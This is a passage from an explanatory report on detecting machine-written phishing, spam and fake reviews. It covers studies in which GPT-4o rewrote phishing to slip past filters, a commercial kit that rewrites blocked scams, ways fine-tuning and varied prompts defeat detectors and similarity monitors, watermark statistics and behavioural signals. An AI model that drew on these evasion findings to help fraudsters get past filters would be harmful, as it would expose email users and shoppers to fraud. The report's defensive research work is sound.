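Padding leaves the suspicious words in the message, but a language model can also write a phishing email without them. A filter may then have no telltale words to select and no hidden text to find.

*Next-Generation Phishing* (Afane, Wei and colleagues, 2024) is an early test of this kind. It took 2,000 emails, half of them phishing, from two older collections and used OpenAI's GPT-4o to reword the phishing emails to avoid detection. It then tested three widely used filters (Gmail's, SpamAssassin and Proofpoint), three conventional classifiers, including naive Bayes, and five language models acting as detectors. All eleven were less accurate on the reworded emails. The originals often contained conspicuous terms such as "royal family", while the new versions used words closer to those in a genuine account notice.

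Because the reworded emails came from the same originals, a change of topic or sender can't explain the drop. But the researchers reworded only the phishing emails, so the test doesn't show what happens when honest senders use language models too. It also measures deliberate evasion, which may lower detection more than a model's ordinary writing would.

Teesside University's *Evaluating spam filters and Stylometric Detection of AI-generated phishing emails* describes a test that included harmless machine-written mail. The researchers sent 63 phishing emails written by GPT-4 to accounts at three large providers. Yahoo blocked 90% of them, Gmail blocked 14%, and Outlook blocked 4%, or only two or three emails.

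Yahoo's filter caught the most phishing, but it also flagged between 58% and 66% of the legitimate emails that a model had written. It was therefore only 1.4 to 1.6 times as likely to flag a phishing email as a legitimate one. If 1% of such mail were phishing, about 1.5% of the flagged emails would be phishing. The filter may have been reacting to something that both groups shared, such as their style or the way the researchers sent them. Outlook flagged none of the legitimate emails but also caught almost no phishing.

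Researchers at Teesside University also report that a classifier trained on features of writing style, such as commands and sentence complexity, reached 96% accuracy. That result could easily not hold for other phishing, because the emails were so few and all came from one model. The researchers acknowledge both limits. Their classifier, which uses a method called XGBoost, later became one of the ten detectors in a much broader test.

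### Ten detectors on human and machine text

Chen and colleagues compared how well ten detectors performed on human-written and machine-written emails, with both phishing and harmless mail in each set. Five detectors came from academic papers and five from industry, including SpamAssassin. The researchers used each detector as its developers had released it, without retraining. The emails came from public datasets from the previous three years that the developers had not reported using for training.

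Their main measure was the Matthews correlation coefficient, or MCC, which combines all four possible outcomes. Write TP for phishing emails that the detector flags, FN for those it misses, FP for harmless emails it flags and TN for those it passes. Then

MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √( (TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN) ).

A perfect detector scores 1, one that guesses scores about 0, and one that is always wrong scores −1. A detector that flags everything gets no credit for catching all the phishing, even though its recall (the true positive rate) is perfect.

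Nine of the ten detectors scored lower on the machine-written sets. SecureNet, the best on human-written phishing, fell from 0.78 to 0.53. The tenth, an industry tool called Email Agent, rose from 0.22 to 0.27 but remained far behind SecureNet.

These scores are easier to interpret as error rates. If half of the emails are phishing and a detector makes mistakes equally often on both kinds, its MCC is 1 minus twice its error rate. On those assumptions, SecureNet's error rate would have risen from 11% to 24%, while Email Agent's would have fallen from 39% to 36%. The actual datasets may have had a different share of phishing, which can change a detector's MCC even if its true and false positive rates stay the same. For example, a monitor that catches 90% of harmful messages with a 1% false positive rate has an MCC of 0.89 when half of the messages are harmful, but only 0.27 when 0.1% are.

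Chen and colleagues warn that the drop could partly reflect dataset shift. The human-written and machine-written emails came from different datasets, which may differ in more than who wrote the text. A detector trained on older phishing may do badly on any new collection. The benchmark also focused on text and left out much of the information a working mail service has about senders.

Two further comparisons avoid part of this problem. In one, the researchers had language models reword the same 1,600 phishing messages by three procedures. The detectors' results differed significantly between the three versions, so wording alone can determine whether a detector catches a message. In the other, they kept the prompts and procedure fixed and changed only the model that wrote the phishing. SecureNet caught 7.4% of the messages written by a DeepSeek model, while the Teesside classifier caught 87.8%.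 The higher catch rate doesn't necessarily make the Teesside classifier better, since a detector that flags most mail would have one too. But the contrast shows that a result for one detector and one model may not hold for another pair.

Both comparisons are between machine-written texts, so they show that wording matters, but not how much of SecureNet's fall from 0.78 to 0.53 was due to machine authorship.

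### Persuasion in honest mail

For their benchmark, Chen and colleagues scored both phishing and harmless emails for six persuasion techniques: authority, liking, reciprocity, social proof (pointing to what others do), scarcity, and commitment. They examined these in 21 pairs, such as authority combined with scarcity.

In human-written email, phishing scored significantly higher than harmless mail on every pair. The rank-biserial correlation, which is the probability that a random phishing email outscores a random harmless one minus the probability of the reverse, ranged from 0.107 to 0.304. This is equivalent to an AUROC of 0.55 to 0.65. No single pair was a strong signal, but a detector could combine the pairs.

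In machine-written email, this pattern largely disappeared. Only two of the 21 pairs were still higher in phishing emails, with correlations of 0.039 and 0.032, equivalent to an AUROC of about 0.52. Seven showed no significant difference, and twelve were slightly higher in harmless emails.

Machine-written phishing scored higher on persuasion than human-written phishing, but for most pairs, the scores of harmless email rose even more. On the pair made up of liking alone, the median score was 0.70 higher in machine-written phishing than in human-written phishing, and 0.81 higher in machine-written harmless email than in human-written harmless email. A friendly, persuasive tone therefore stopped being a sign of phishing mainly because models gave harmless email the same tone.

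This kind of camouflage requires no effort from an attacker. As more honest senders use language models, a filter's model of normal mail goes out of date, and cues that once marked fraud start to produce false alarms. Retraining on recent harmless mail can correct the false alarms, but the filter still cannot use wording to detect fraud where fraudulent and honest mail are worded alike. Dataset shift is again a concern, because the machine-written harmless emails also came from particular collections and may not represent what honest senders write with AI.

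The effect of persuasive language also varied by detector. Machine-written phishing with high liking scores was more likely to get past SecureNet, but the open-source spam filter Rspamd and the Teesside classifier were more likely to catch it.

### What the missed messages lacked

Chen and colleagues also compared phishing emails that a detector caught with those it missed. They took machine-written phishing emails that SecureNet had caught and split them by whether PhishingV3, the best industry detector, had also caught them. The table shows how often certain cues appeared in the emails that PhishingV3 missed, compared with those that both detectors caught. The ranges cover five language models.

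| Cue | Frequency in messages that PhishingV3 missed |
|---|---|
| Urgency | 23 to 41 percentage points lower |
| Mentions of a login or account | 17 to 34 points lower |
| Requests to submit information | 17 to 28 points lower |
| Conversational wording | From 1 point lower to 4 points higher, not significant |

A natural, conversational style made almost no difference to whether PhishingV3 caught a message. The messages it missed were more likely to lack explicit pressure and demands, which it seems to have relied on. Among the 1,600 reworded messages, those from the procedure that allowed the freest rewriting showed a similar pattern. Urgency cues were about 15 percentage points less common in the emails that detectors missed than in those they caught, and mentions of a login or account were 36 to 38 points less common.

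The researchers stress that these are correlations, and the missed messages may have differed in other ways. Still, the results suggest that fluency is a smaller problem for these detectors than the absence of alarming details. They also fit the Barracuda study, in which machine-written and human-written attacks were equally urgent on average. If attackers used a model only to correct their English, most of the cues would remain, and a filter that relies on urgency could still catch many of their emails.

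Chen and colleagues argue that phishing emails reworded to be less explicit still had the same purpose and asked for the same actions, and they recommend detectors that model the intent and the requested action instead of the phrasing. Such a filter would come closer to detecting the part of a fraud that is hardest to disguise, such as the new account number in the Grand Rapids fraud.

Benchmarks like these also use a fixed set of messages, whereas a real attacker can try again. Udinmwen (2026), in *New AI phishing engine plugs into six chatbots to rewrite blocked scams*, reported in November on a $6,000 commercial kit that automatically rewrites phishing emails after a filter blocks them. If each version of a message independently had a 10% chance of getting past a filter, at least one of ten versions would succeed 65% of the time. But if the sender tried all ten on the live filter, the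 nine or so blocked versions would also give the operator evidence of the attack, provided that the operator could link them to the same sender.

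## Detecting machine authorship, and why it does not reveal intent

Barracuda's study estimated that language models write about half of all spam. A filter might therefore look for machine writing, whatever the message is about. Some detectors measure how predictable a text is, some learn from labelled examples, and some look for a watermark that the generator added.

### Predictability scores

At each step, a language model gives every possible next word a probability, and it mostly writes words that it rates as likely. People choose unlikely words more often. A detector can run a text through a model and average the logarithms of these probabilities:

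score = (1/n) × the sum, over the n words, of ln P(word | the words before it)

A score of −2.3 means the model was about as uncertain as if it had been choosing among ten equally likely words each time, and a score of −3.4 corresponds to thirty words. The detector flags texts that score above some threshold, because they are unusually predictable.

*When Detection Fails* (Dawkins, Fraser and Kiritchenko, 2025) describes several refinements. One of them, Binoculars, compares how improbable a text is under one model with how improbable that model's predictions are under a second model. This helps with unusual subjects, which can make a text improbable whether a person or a machine wrote it.

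Predictability scores need no training examples, but someone still has to set the threshold using similar texts. They work best with the probabilities of the model that wrote the text, which outsiders usually can't get for closed models. They are less reliable on short texts, which give the detector few words to average. They can also mistake generic human writing for machine text, since a standard payment reminder is predictable even if a person wrote it.

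### Trained classifiers

A trained classifier learns from examples of human and machine text, and can use any regular difference between them, such as how often certain words appear. According to Epoch AI, a research organisation, the commercial detectors Pangram and Originality.ai work this way, while GPTZero relies on how predictable a text is and how much that predictability varies within it. Pangram's developers also search for human texts that the classifier wrongly flags as machine-written and add them to its training data.

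Classifiers need recent examples, because new models write differently. In *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing*, Nakajima and Mizuno (2026) had 23 model versions rewrite 4,000 scientific abstracts from before ChatGPT. They trained classifiers on the results and set each threshold to flag 1% of human-written abstracts. Classifiers trained on rewrites by the version under test caught a median of 99.9% of that version's rewrites.

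Classifiers trained only on the same company's earlier versions still caught more than 85% of rewrites by 18 of 20 model versions. But they caught 26.6% for OpenAI's GPT-5 and 3.8% for Meta's Muse-Glimmer, the two versions whose vocabulary had changed most from their predecessors. Classifiers trained on newer versions can also miss text from older ones. Those trained on any of OpenAI's three latest versions caught at most 0.2% of GPT-4's rewrites.

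An institution could run a separate classifier for each version and flag a text if any of them identifies it as machine-written. Running all 23 caught at least 98.6% of each version's rewrites, but it also flagged 11.9% of human-written abstracts, because each classifier added its own false alarms. A single classifier trained on all 23 versions flagged only 0.8% of human-written abstracts but missed a third of Muse-Glimmer's rewrites.

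### Watermarks

A watermark is a statistical pattern that the generator adds as it writes. In the common "greenlist" method, a secret key and the preceding text pick out a share γ of the vocabulary as "green" for each new word. The generator then favours green words by multiplying their combined odds by e^δ. A detector with the same key counts the green words in a text of T words and calculates

z = (green words − γT) / √( Tγ(1 − γ) ).

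Without a watermark, z is usually close to 0. *Stability-Aware Feature Design for Robust Watermark Detection in Machine-Generated Text* (2026) uses γ = 0.25 and δ = 1.5, which multiplies the odds of choosing a green word by 4.5. If the model had no preference among words, 60% of its choices would be green instead of 25%. A 200-word text would have about 120 green words instead of 50, giving a z of 11.4, which practically never happens by chance. A 20-word text would have about 12 instead of 5, and an unmarked text of that length would reach 12 about once in 1,000 cases.

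Real text leaves the generator less choice. After "Please find", the word "attached" is almost certain, and the green bonus hardly changes that. If the most likely word had a 99% probability at every step, the green share would rise only from 25% to 26%, and z for 200 words would average about 0.3. Short, generic messages are therefore the hardest to watermark. *TTMark* (2026) proposes treating words in pairs, which raises z in predictable text by a factor of about √2, as much as doubling the length of the text would.

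European law is making watermarks more common. Since 2 August 2026, providers have had to mark AI-generated text in a machine-readable form, although systems already on the market had until 2 December (Ball, 2026, *Your AI Content Is Getting a Hidden Watermark*). According to *Anthropic starts marking all of Claude’s output worldwide* (Stanciuc, 2026), Anthropic began watermarking Claude's output worldwide in August.

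Watermarking still depends on the cooperation of whoever generates the text. Someone who runs a downloadable model on their own computer can leave the watermark out, so its absence is weak evidence that a person wrote the text. Ball adds that most people who see marked content have no access to the detectors.

### Tests in which detection failed

*Large Language Models as 'Hidden Persuaders'* (Meng, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) reports a study in which 288 adults in the United Kingdom judged whether 50 product reviews were genuine or fake. Half were genuine Amazon reviews, and half were imitations written by OpenAI's o1 model. People judged 50.8% of the reviews correctly, about what they would get by guessing. They called 35.8% of the machine-written reviews and 34.2% of the genuine ones fake, so a verdict of "fake" had a likelihood ratio of only 1.05.

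Seven language models did no better, with accuracies from 36% to 50%. Most of them labelled nearly every review genuine, and o1 detected only about 1% of the reviews it had written. The models' confidence ratings averaged 86 out of 100, compared with 67 for the people.

Dawkins and colleagues tested detection on Twitter posts about 11 controversial topics. Half of the posts were machine-written, so guessing would be right half of the time. Under ideal conditions, with a classifier trained on the same model's output, detection was 99.9% accurate for posts by GPT-4o. After the researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o (trained it further) on 2,000 ordinary tweets, the accuracy of a classifier trained on the new model's output was 71.6%. The accuracy of GPTZero, which they used as sold, fell from 94.5% to 49.4%, and that of human readers fell from 61% to 54%.

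Fine-tuning seems to have removed much of the distinctive style that detectors rely on. Before fine-tuning, GPT-4o's posts had far more emojis than human posts (rank-biserial correlation of 0.92) and were usually longer. After fine-tuning, both differences almost disappeared.

A defender would also usually do worse than 71.6%, because they would rarely have samples from an attacker's private model. Even training a classifier on text from a close relative of that model reduced its accuracy. For one small fine-tuned model, accuracy fell from 86.4% to 78.2% when the training examples came from another copy that the researchers had fine-tuned on more of the same tweets.

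### Tests in which detection worked

In *Adversarial Creation and Detection of AI-Generated Social Bot Content*, Trokhymovych, Baeza-Yates and colleagues (2026) trained classifiers on pairs of messages from Reddit and Telegram. Each pair contained a real user's message and a model's attempt to write what that user might have said at the same point in the conversation. Because the two messages shared a topic and setting, the classifiers had to learn subtler differences.

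The researchers then tried the classifiers on real bots. *Anatomy of an AI-powered malicious social botnet* (2023) had identified 1,140 Twitter accounts that appeared to use ChatGPT, and reported that the text classifiers of the time could not distinguish them from human accounts. On single messages, the best new classifiers had an AUROC of 0.72, compared with 0.54 to 0.62 for existing detectors. Averaging the scores of each account's messages raised one classifier's AUROC to 0.99.

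With 20 messages per account, it was about 0.97. If the messages were independent and their scores followed bell curves of equal width, 20 messages would have raised it from 0.72 to about 0.995, so the messages probably repeated some of the same evidence. Trokhymovych and colleagues warn that these bots were relatively easy to spot. They date from 2023, and researchers found them because some of their posts revealed that they were bots.

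Independent audits of commercial detectors are even more favourable. In *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, Jabarian and Imas (2025) tested detectors on 1,992 human passages of six kinds and machine-written counterparts from four models. The table shows their results for Amazon reviews, which averaged about 80 words.

| Detector | Human reviews wrongly flagged | Machine-written reviews missed, by model |
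|---|---|---|
| Pangram | 0.5% | 0% to 0.5% |
| Originality.ai | 1.7% | 0% to 1.6% |
| GPTZero | 2.4% | 0.5% to 5% |
| An open-source classifier trained on GPT-2 output | 31% | 26% to 51% |

Jabarian and Imas tuned each threshold on the same passages they used for testing, which makes all the detectors look somewhat better. At a fixed threshold of 0.5, Pangram flagged no human-written passages in any of the six kinds and missed 1.3% to 2.7% of the machine-written ones.

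Epoch AI's 2026 audit tested three detectors on 495 human-written passages of about 500 words each. Pangram and GPTZero flagged none of them, and Originality.ai flagged 19, of which 16 were fiction. If the passages are independent, zero errors in 495 is still consistent with a false positive rate of up to about 0.6%. All three detectors caught nearly all text that models wrote from simple prompts. When models imitated a particular author's style, the detectors missed 10% to 18% of passages overall and about a quarter or more of the scientific ones.

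### Why the results need not conflict

Detection of machine-written Amazon reviews was close to guessing in Meng and colleagues' study and nearly perfect in Jabarian and Imas's audit. Meng and colleagues tested only people and general-purpose language models, not a trained detector, so their subtitle's claim that fake reviews are "indistinguishable to humans and machines" is too broad. But the audit doesn't refute their result, because its machine-written reviews came from a different prompt and nobody seems to have run the original 50 through Pangram.

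Other differences come from the generator. Dawkins and colleagues changed the model itself, while Jabarian and Imas mostly tested text in models' usual styles. Trokhymovych and colleagues got their highest score on whole accounts, not single tweets.

Nakajima and Mizuno's test of Pangram helps explain both sets of results. Pangram flagged only 1 of 5,000 human-written abstracts (0.02%), but it missed 6.5% of GPT-5's rewrites and 79.8% of Muse-Glimmer's. Even for Muse-Glimmer, a flag would have a likelihood ratio of about 1,000 as evidence of machine authorship, or about 180 if the true false positive rate were at the top of its confidence interval. A pass would have a ratio of 0.8, which is hardly evidence at all. On text like this, a good commercial detector's flags deserve much more trust than its passes.

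### From authorship to harm

Knowing for certain whether a person or a model wrote a message may be little help in judging whether it is harmful. Suppose models write 80% of harmful messages and 50% of harmless ones. The likelihood ratio for machine authorship is then 80/50, or 1.6. If 0.1% of all messages are harmful, learning that a model wrote a message raises the chance that it is harmful to only 0.16%.

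In a million messages, a perfect detector of machine writing would flag 800 of the 1,000 harmful ones along with 499,500 harmless ones. Its likelihood ratio for harm would be 1.60, barely above the 1.59 of a detector that caught 90% of machine-written text and wrongly flagged 1% of human text. The limit comes from how often honest people use machines to write. The next table shows this by holding the machine-written share of harmful messages at 80% and changing only the share for harmless messages.

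| Harmless messages written by models | Likelihood ratio | Chance that a machine-written message is harmful |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 80 | 7.4% |
| 10% | 8 | 0.79% |
| 50% | 1.6 | 0.16% |
| 80% | 1 | 0.10% |
| 95% | 0.84 | 0.08% |

Machine authorship could have been a useful warning when few honest people used language models. It becomes less useful as more of them do, and can even become weak evidence that a message is honest. Barracuda's study estimated that 14% of business email compromise messages were machine-written in April 2025. If models wrote more than 14% of honest business email at that time, a machine-written message was less likely than average to be this kind of fraud.

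The share of honest text written with models is hard to measure, but it is no longer small in some fields. Nakajima and Mizuno cite an estimate that models helped write at least 13.5% of the biomedical abstracts published in 2024.

The label "machine-written" also covers very different uses of a model. *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (2026) tested detectors on human-written abstracts that a model had lightly edited. Pangram flagged 64% to 80% of them and GPTZero 38% to 49%, although neither flagged any of the unedited originals from 2013 to 2015. The flags were correct in that a model had changed the text, but such editing can be innocent. *A Browser-based Open Source Assistant for Multimodal Content Verification* (2026) likewise distinguishes machine text that suggests low credibility from legitimate translation and grammar correction.

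A monitor watching an AI agent cannot use machine authorship as evidence of harm. A model writes everything the agent produces, harmful or harmless, so the likelihood ratio is exactly 1.

### Where authorship still matters

Authorship is more informative when a text's value depends on a particular person having written it. A product review is supposed to report a customer's experience, and a witness statement is supposed to report what the witness saw. The same applies to political posts from supposed private individuals. Dawkins and colleagues point out that in astroturfing, the faking of popular support, the opinions need not be false. Readers are deceived into believing in a crowd that doesn't exist, so evidence that one model wrote hundreds of the posts bears directly on the harm.

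The base rate may also be higher in these settings. Meng and colleagues cite a 2023 British government study that found at least one in ten reviews on third-party shopping sites was probably fake. Suppose one in ten reviews is fake, and models write 60% of the fake reviews and 5% of the genuine ones. The likelihood ratio is then 12, and a machine-written review has a 57% chance of being fake. If models wrote 30% of genuine reviews, the chance would fall to 18%.

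Even 57% would justify no more than a closer look, because some real customers dictate a few points and let a model write them up, and a witness may need a translator. A site can ask for proof of purchase, which Meng and colleagues consider essential now that wording is so unreliable as evidence, and an investigator can question the witness.

### The cost of false accusations

Nakajima and Mizuno note that in scientific publishing, undisclosed machine text that passes as human burdens reviewers and editors, while a wrongly flagged author has to contest the verdict and may have a paper rejected. In 2026, the AI conference NeurIPS screened one of its tracks with a commercial detector and rejected 178 submissions without review, 18.4% of the total.

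That implies about 970 submissions. If Pangram, the detector it used, had the same error rate on these as on the human-written abstracts, it would have wrongly flagged about one paper at most. But that rate applies to text written without any help from a model, and authors who used a model for light editing are much more likely to be flagged.

The rules for using a detector can also multiply its errors. In *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026), GPTZero's false positive rate per essay rose about tenfold when the researchers also counted "mixed" labels and low-confidence results. Applicants also submit several essays, each of which could be falsely flagged. If the false positive rate were 1% per essay and errors were independent, an honest applicant with five essays would have a 4.9% chance of at least one false flag.

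Detectors may wrongly flag people writing in a second language more often than other writers. Dawkins and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Liang and colleagues as evidence that some groups may face more false flags, including people with different language skills. A likely reason is that writers with smaller vocabularies produce more predictable text. It is unclear from the recent audits whether commercial detectors still have this bias, because Epoch AI used well-known writers and Jabarian and Imas did not report results by first language.

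Second-language writers also have more reason to ask a model for help with grammar or translation. A detector may then correctly identify the model's involvement, while the person reading its report misjudges the author. The problem also occurs in Arabic. *AI Text Detectors and the Misclassification of Slightly Polished Arabic Text* (2025) found that Originality.ai flagged 88% of human-written articles after certain models had slightly polished them.

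Trokhymovych and colleagues advise against using their classifiers for automatic bans and say that a person should review any case before punishment. The reviewer needs more than the text itself, since Meng and colleagues' participants could do no better than guess. An author's earlier drafts or a customer's order history would give the reviewer evidence the detector did not have.

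## What senders do: behavioural evidence from single accounts and groups

A customer's order history is a behavioural signal, and review sites hold many others, such as how often people post and how far their ratings differ from everyone else's. The classic comparison of such signals with the wording of reviews is *What Yelp Fake Review Filter Might Be Doing?* (Mukherjee, Venkataraman and colleagues, 2013), which used hotel and restaurant reviews from Yelp.

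### Fake reviews on Yelp

At the time, wording looked like strong evidence of whether a review was fake. In 2011, Ott and colleagues had bought 400 favourable reviews of 20 popular Chicago hotels from anonymous online workers for $1 each, and compared them with 400 five-star TripAdvisor reviews of the same hotels. A classifier that used only words and pairs of neighbouring words told the two sets apart with 89.6% accuracy.

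Mukherjee and colleagues applied the same method to Yelp, which moves reviews that its software finds suspicious to a separate public list. Yelp had filtered about 14% of the reviews in their collection. On equal numbers of filtered and unfiltered restaurant reviews, the classifier was right 67.8% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. On hotel reviews, limited to popular hotels and high ratings to match the earlier study, it was right 67.6% of the time. A classifier trained on the paid workers' reviews was right only 53% to 55% of the time on Yelp's reviews.

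To find out why, the researchers measured how far word frequencies differed between fake and other reviews. They used the Jensen-Shannon divergence,

JS = ½ KL(F, M) + ½ KL(N, M)

where F and N are the word frequencies in fake and non-fake reviews, M is the average of the two, and KL is relative entropy, the measure that Cachin used for steganography. With logarithms to base 2, JS runs from 0 for identical frequencies to 1 for collections with no word in common. It equals the average number of bits that a single word provides about which collection it came from, if both are equally likely. The greeting in the earlier example, which opens 60% of harmful messages and 40% of harmless ones, has a JS of 0.03.

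The divergence was 0.274 for the paid workers' reviews, but only 0.118 for Yelp's hotels and 0.096 for its restaurants. Small collections can inflate the divergence because many rare words appear on only one side by chance. But a set with 416 filtered hotel reviews, about as many as the workers wrote, still gave only 0.125. Mukherjee and colleagues suggest that the workers knew little about the hotels and had little reason to try hard. The people who wrote the filtered reviews mostly used the same words as other reviewers. They overused a few, such as "nice", "deal" and "comfort", but too few for a classifier to find these words in every fake review.

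Their habits differed much more than their vocabulary.

| Habit | Authors of filtered reviews | Other reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| Most reviews posted in one day | 75% posted six or more | 90% never posted more than three |
| Share of ratings with four or five stars | Above 80% for 85% of them | Varied widely |
| Average length of a review | Mostly 135 words or fewer | Above 200 words for 92% of them |
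| Average distance from other ratings of the same business | 2.5 stars or more for 80% of them | Mostly within 0.6 stars |
| Highest similarity between two of their own reviews (0 to 1) | Above 0.3 for 70% of them | At most 0.18 for 70% of them |

A classifier that used only these five features was right 83.2% of the time for hotels and 82.8% for restaurants. The 86% in the paper's conclusions is for restaurants, with word pairs added to the features.

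Review length contributed the most. Removing it lowered accuracy by 4 to 5 points, while removing the share of positive ratings lowered it by about 4. Each of the other three features contributed less than 2 points. This matters more now than it did in 2013, because a sender can use a language model to lengthen a review with almost no effort, and also to make one account's reviews less alike. Length and similarity describe a reviewer's habits, but they come from the text, so they are easier to change than ratings or posting rates.

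The accuracy figures also come from balanced samples. For hotels, the published results imply that the behavioural classifier flagged 85% of the filtered reviews and about 19% of the others, a likelihood ratio of 4.5. The word-pair classifier flagged 80% and 51%, a ratio of 1.6. At Yelp's actual filtering rate of 14%, about 43% of the behavioural classifier's flags would agree with Yelp's filter, compared with 20% of the word-pair classifier's.

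### The trouble with Yelp's labels

In all of these results, a review counts as fake if Yelp filtered it. Yelp's method is a trade secret, and Mukherjee and colleagues infer that it may rely on behaviour. If it does, the comparison is partly circular. Suppose a filter hid every review by anyone who had posted more than five in a day, and half of those reviews were honest. A classifier that counted reviews per day would match the filter perfectly, but half of its flags would be wrong. The poor result for wording has the same weakness. A filter that ignored wording might leave few verbal differences between filtered and unfiltered reviews, even if fake and honest reviews differed a lot in wording.

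The researchers dealt with part of the problem by leaving out signals that filtering changes, such as usefulness votes, which hidden reviews rarely receive. They also argue that the strong statistical link between abnormal habits and filtering shows the labels are trustworthy. But a filter built on those habits would produce the same link whether its decisions were right or wrong, so checking the labels requires labels from another source.

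### Sellers who bought reviews

He, Hollenbeck and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting fake review buyers using network structure*, observed the market directly to identify products with bought reviews. Amazon sellers recruit reviewers in private Facebook groups, which averaged about 16,000 members. A reviewer buys the product and posts a five-star review, and the seller refunds the price through PayPal, sometimes adding a commission. Research assistants sampled about 1,500 products from these groups between October 2019 and June 2020, and the researchers compared them with 2,714 competing products from the same search results.

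The researchers trained classifiers on 80% of the products and tested them on the rest. The network classifier used links between products with shared reviewers. The metadata classifier used features such as ratings, the time between reviews and how similar a product's reviews were.

| Evidence | Accuracy | Review buyers caught | Other products flagged | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared reviewers (network) | 82% | 80% | 16% | 0.89 |
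| Metadata | 81% | 75% | 14% | 0.87 |
| Words in the reviews | 77% | 56% | 7% | 0.86 |
| Everything, including images | 86% | 83% | 12% | 0.93 |

Behaviour was still a better signal than wording, but by about 5 percentage points of accuracy, compared with 15 to 19 on Yelp. The network classifier caught 80% of buyers and the word classifier caught 56%, but this gap partly reflects their different decision thresholds, since the word classifier also raised less than half as many false alarms. The word classifier's AUROC was only 0.03 lower.

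Yelp's labels may therefore have exaggerated the advantage of behavioural evidence. However, the two studies covered different sites, and He and colleagues judged whole products, so the word classifier could pool all of a product's reviews. Their reviews also date from before ChatGPT, when changing the wording took more work. Some of the apparent false alarms may have been correct, because the seller of a competing product could have bought reviews somewhere else.

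For *The Fault in the Stars*, Oak (2021) infiltrated a similar service and studied 1,600 products whose sellers were seeking reviews. Neither off-the-shelf detectors nor Amazon's countermeasures worked well against the service. Asking for proof of purchase, as Meng and colleagues recommend, would not have helped here, because real customers had bought the products.

### What it costs to fake conduct

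Sellers who buy fake reviews can get different wording more easily than different reviewers. Suppose two sellers each pick 50 reviewers at random from the same group of 16,000. Their products will share 50 × 50 / 16,000, or about 0.16 reviewers, on average. That is about 380 times the average of 0.0004 for two products with 50 honest reviews each, if their customers come at random from the 6.1 million people who reviewed Amazon's home and kitchen goods.

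The real ratio is lower because honest customers don't choose products at random. Someone who reviews a coffee grinder is more likely than most to review a coffee machine. Still, a seller can reduce the overlap only by recruiting from a larger pool, and each review costs the seller the price of the product.

He and colleagues also looked for this pattern among 65,000 home and kitchen products, using an algorithm that sorted the products into 20 clusters without any labels. Two clusters held 3.4% of the products but about 70% of those that the researchers' classifier identified as review buyers. The classifier relied heavily on the same network features, so this result shows that suspicious products sit close together but is weaker evidence that they all bought reviews.

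Hiding other kinds of behaviour also takes time or money. If a site investigates any account that posts more than three reviews in a day, a service that wants to post 300 a day without being investigated needs at least 100 accounts. Each account may need its own phone number, payment card and internet address, and an older account with an ordinary history takes time to build or money to buy. A language model can reword the 300 reviews for almost nothing. The posting limit caps how many reviews each account can post without being investigated, though it doesn't stop the fraud.

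Some conduct is impossible to avoid at any price, since a bought review has to raise the product's rating.

Organised groups give up some effectiveness to look normal. *Detecting Fake Reviewer Groups in Dynamic Networks* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes groups that coordinate in private channels and review the same product at different times, so that no sudden burst appears. Spacing out the reviews makes them less useful to the seller, who wants good ratings early, while the product has few others.

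### Patterns across accounts

A monitor must compare products to find the reviewers they share. It can also compare senders, looking for accounts that act at the same time, send people to the same site or make the same request. Some groups send the same message in different words, which a filter for exact copies will miss.

A monitor can find such texts with embeddings. A model converts each text into a long list of numbers, and texts with similar meanings get lists that point in similar directions. Cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two lists, is 1 when they point the same way and close to 0 for most unrelated texts.

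Mathur, Liu and colleagues, in *Scalable Detection of Adversarial Synthetic Slop and Coordinated Media Abuse*, describe how Google combines embeddings with behaviour to find mass-produced AI spam on a video platform. Text embeddings help the system recognise scripts that follow one template. The system also measures how fast a channel uploads and how soon after its creation the uploads began. A separate component checks for signs that one operator runs several channels, such as shared infrastructure and matching activity over time. The system identifies a group when the channels appear to be linked and their content is similar and appears synthetic. The link requirement is partly meant to protect individuals who are only experimenting with AI tools.

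For stories read by synthetic voices, 95% of the violations that the content classifier automatically flagged were real, and it caught 83% of all violations. For sexual content, its flags were just as accurate, but it caught only 68% of violations. Its automatic approvals could be less reliable, and 28% of them were wrong in the test for a category of shocking videos that bears on child safety.

An abstract under the same title, by Liu, Orten and colleagues (2026), reports that the system removed 50,000 clusters with 130,000 channels in six months. That is an average of 2.6 channels per cluster, so many of the groups must have been very small. Mathur and colleagues give an overturn rate below 1%, although that figure might leave out creators who never appealed. Google doesn't disclose the signals that link channels, and the paper doesn't report how well sentence similarity works without them.

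Some operators vary their videos too much for this kind of grouping. *The Synthetic Gap* presents another Google system, SAFE, for these cases. One AI agent studies how channels are related, another looks for unnatural patterns of time and place, and a third examines the content. A fourth combines their findings.

### When unrelated people send similar text

Two messages with nearly the same meaning once suggested a common template, and therefore a common sender. Language models weaken that inference, because unrelated people can get similar text from the same model or even from different ones. Jiang and colleagues found average similarities of 0.71 to 0.82 between different models' answers to the same request. When asked for a motto for a self-help page, two versions of Alibaba's Qwen model gave identical answers.

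Schaeffer and colleagues asked 15 models for a metaphor about time, and 80.5% of the answers compared it to a river. A monitor might wrongly flag hundreds of accounts posting about the river of time as a campaign. People like this metaphor too, so some of the sameness would exist without models.

A monitor needs a baseline for how similar honest messages on the same subject usually are. In Schaeffer and colleagues' data, only about one in 2,000 pairs of answers to unrelated prompts had a similarity above 0.8, compared with 20% to 32% of pairs of different ideas written in response to the same prompt. A threshold set using random pairs of messages could therefore produce 400 to 640 times as many chance matches as expected when applied to messages on one subject. The number of pairs also grows quickly with the number of messages. A thousand enquiries form 499,500 pairs, and if 20% of them exceeded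 the threshold, there would be 99,900 matches to explain.

Similar text can still expose a careless operator who sends a model the same request a thousand times, but a more careful operator can vary the request. In Schaeffer and colleagues' test, the most effective prompt changes reduced the most common idea from 48% to about 35% of the answers they could classify. Honest users have no reason to vary their requests this way, so a monitor that looks only for similar text may flag them more often than a careful fraudster.

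### Thirty estate agents and one request

Proofpoint described a campaign in October 2026 that avoided similar text. The Hacker News reports that one attacker wrote to more than 30 estate agents at the same company. Each agent heard from a different account, about a different property and in different words. The opening questions were ordinary, such as whether a viewing was possible that week. Every conversation ended with a request to join a video meeting.

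In one case, the first enquiry came at 2:58 a.m. Thirteen minutes later, the sender followed up with an invitation to a meeting that supposedly needed the agent's "immediate attention". The link redirected the agent to an unrelated site, but reputation checks found nothing wrong because it began with a genuine google.com address.

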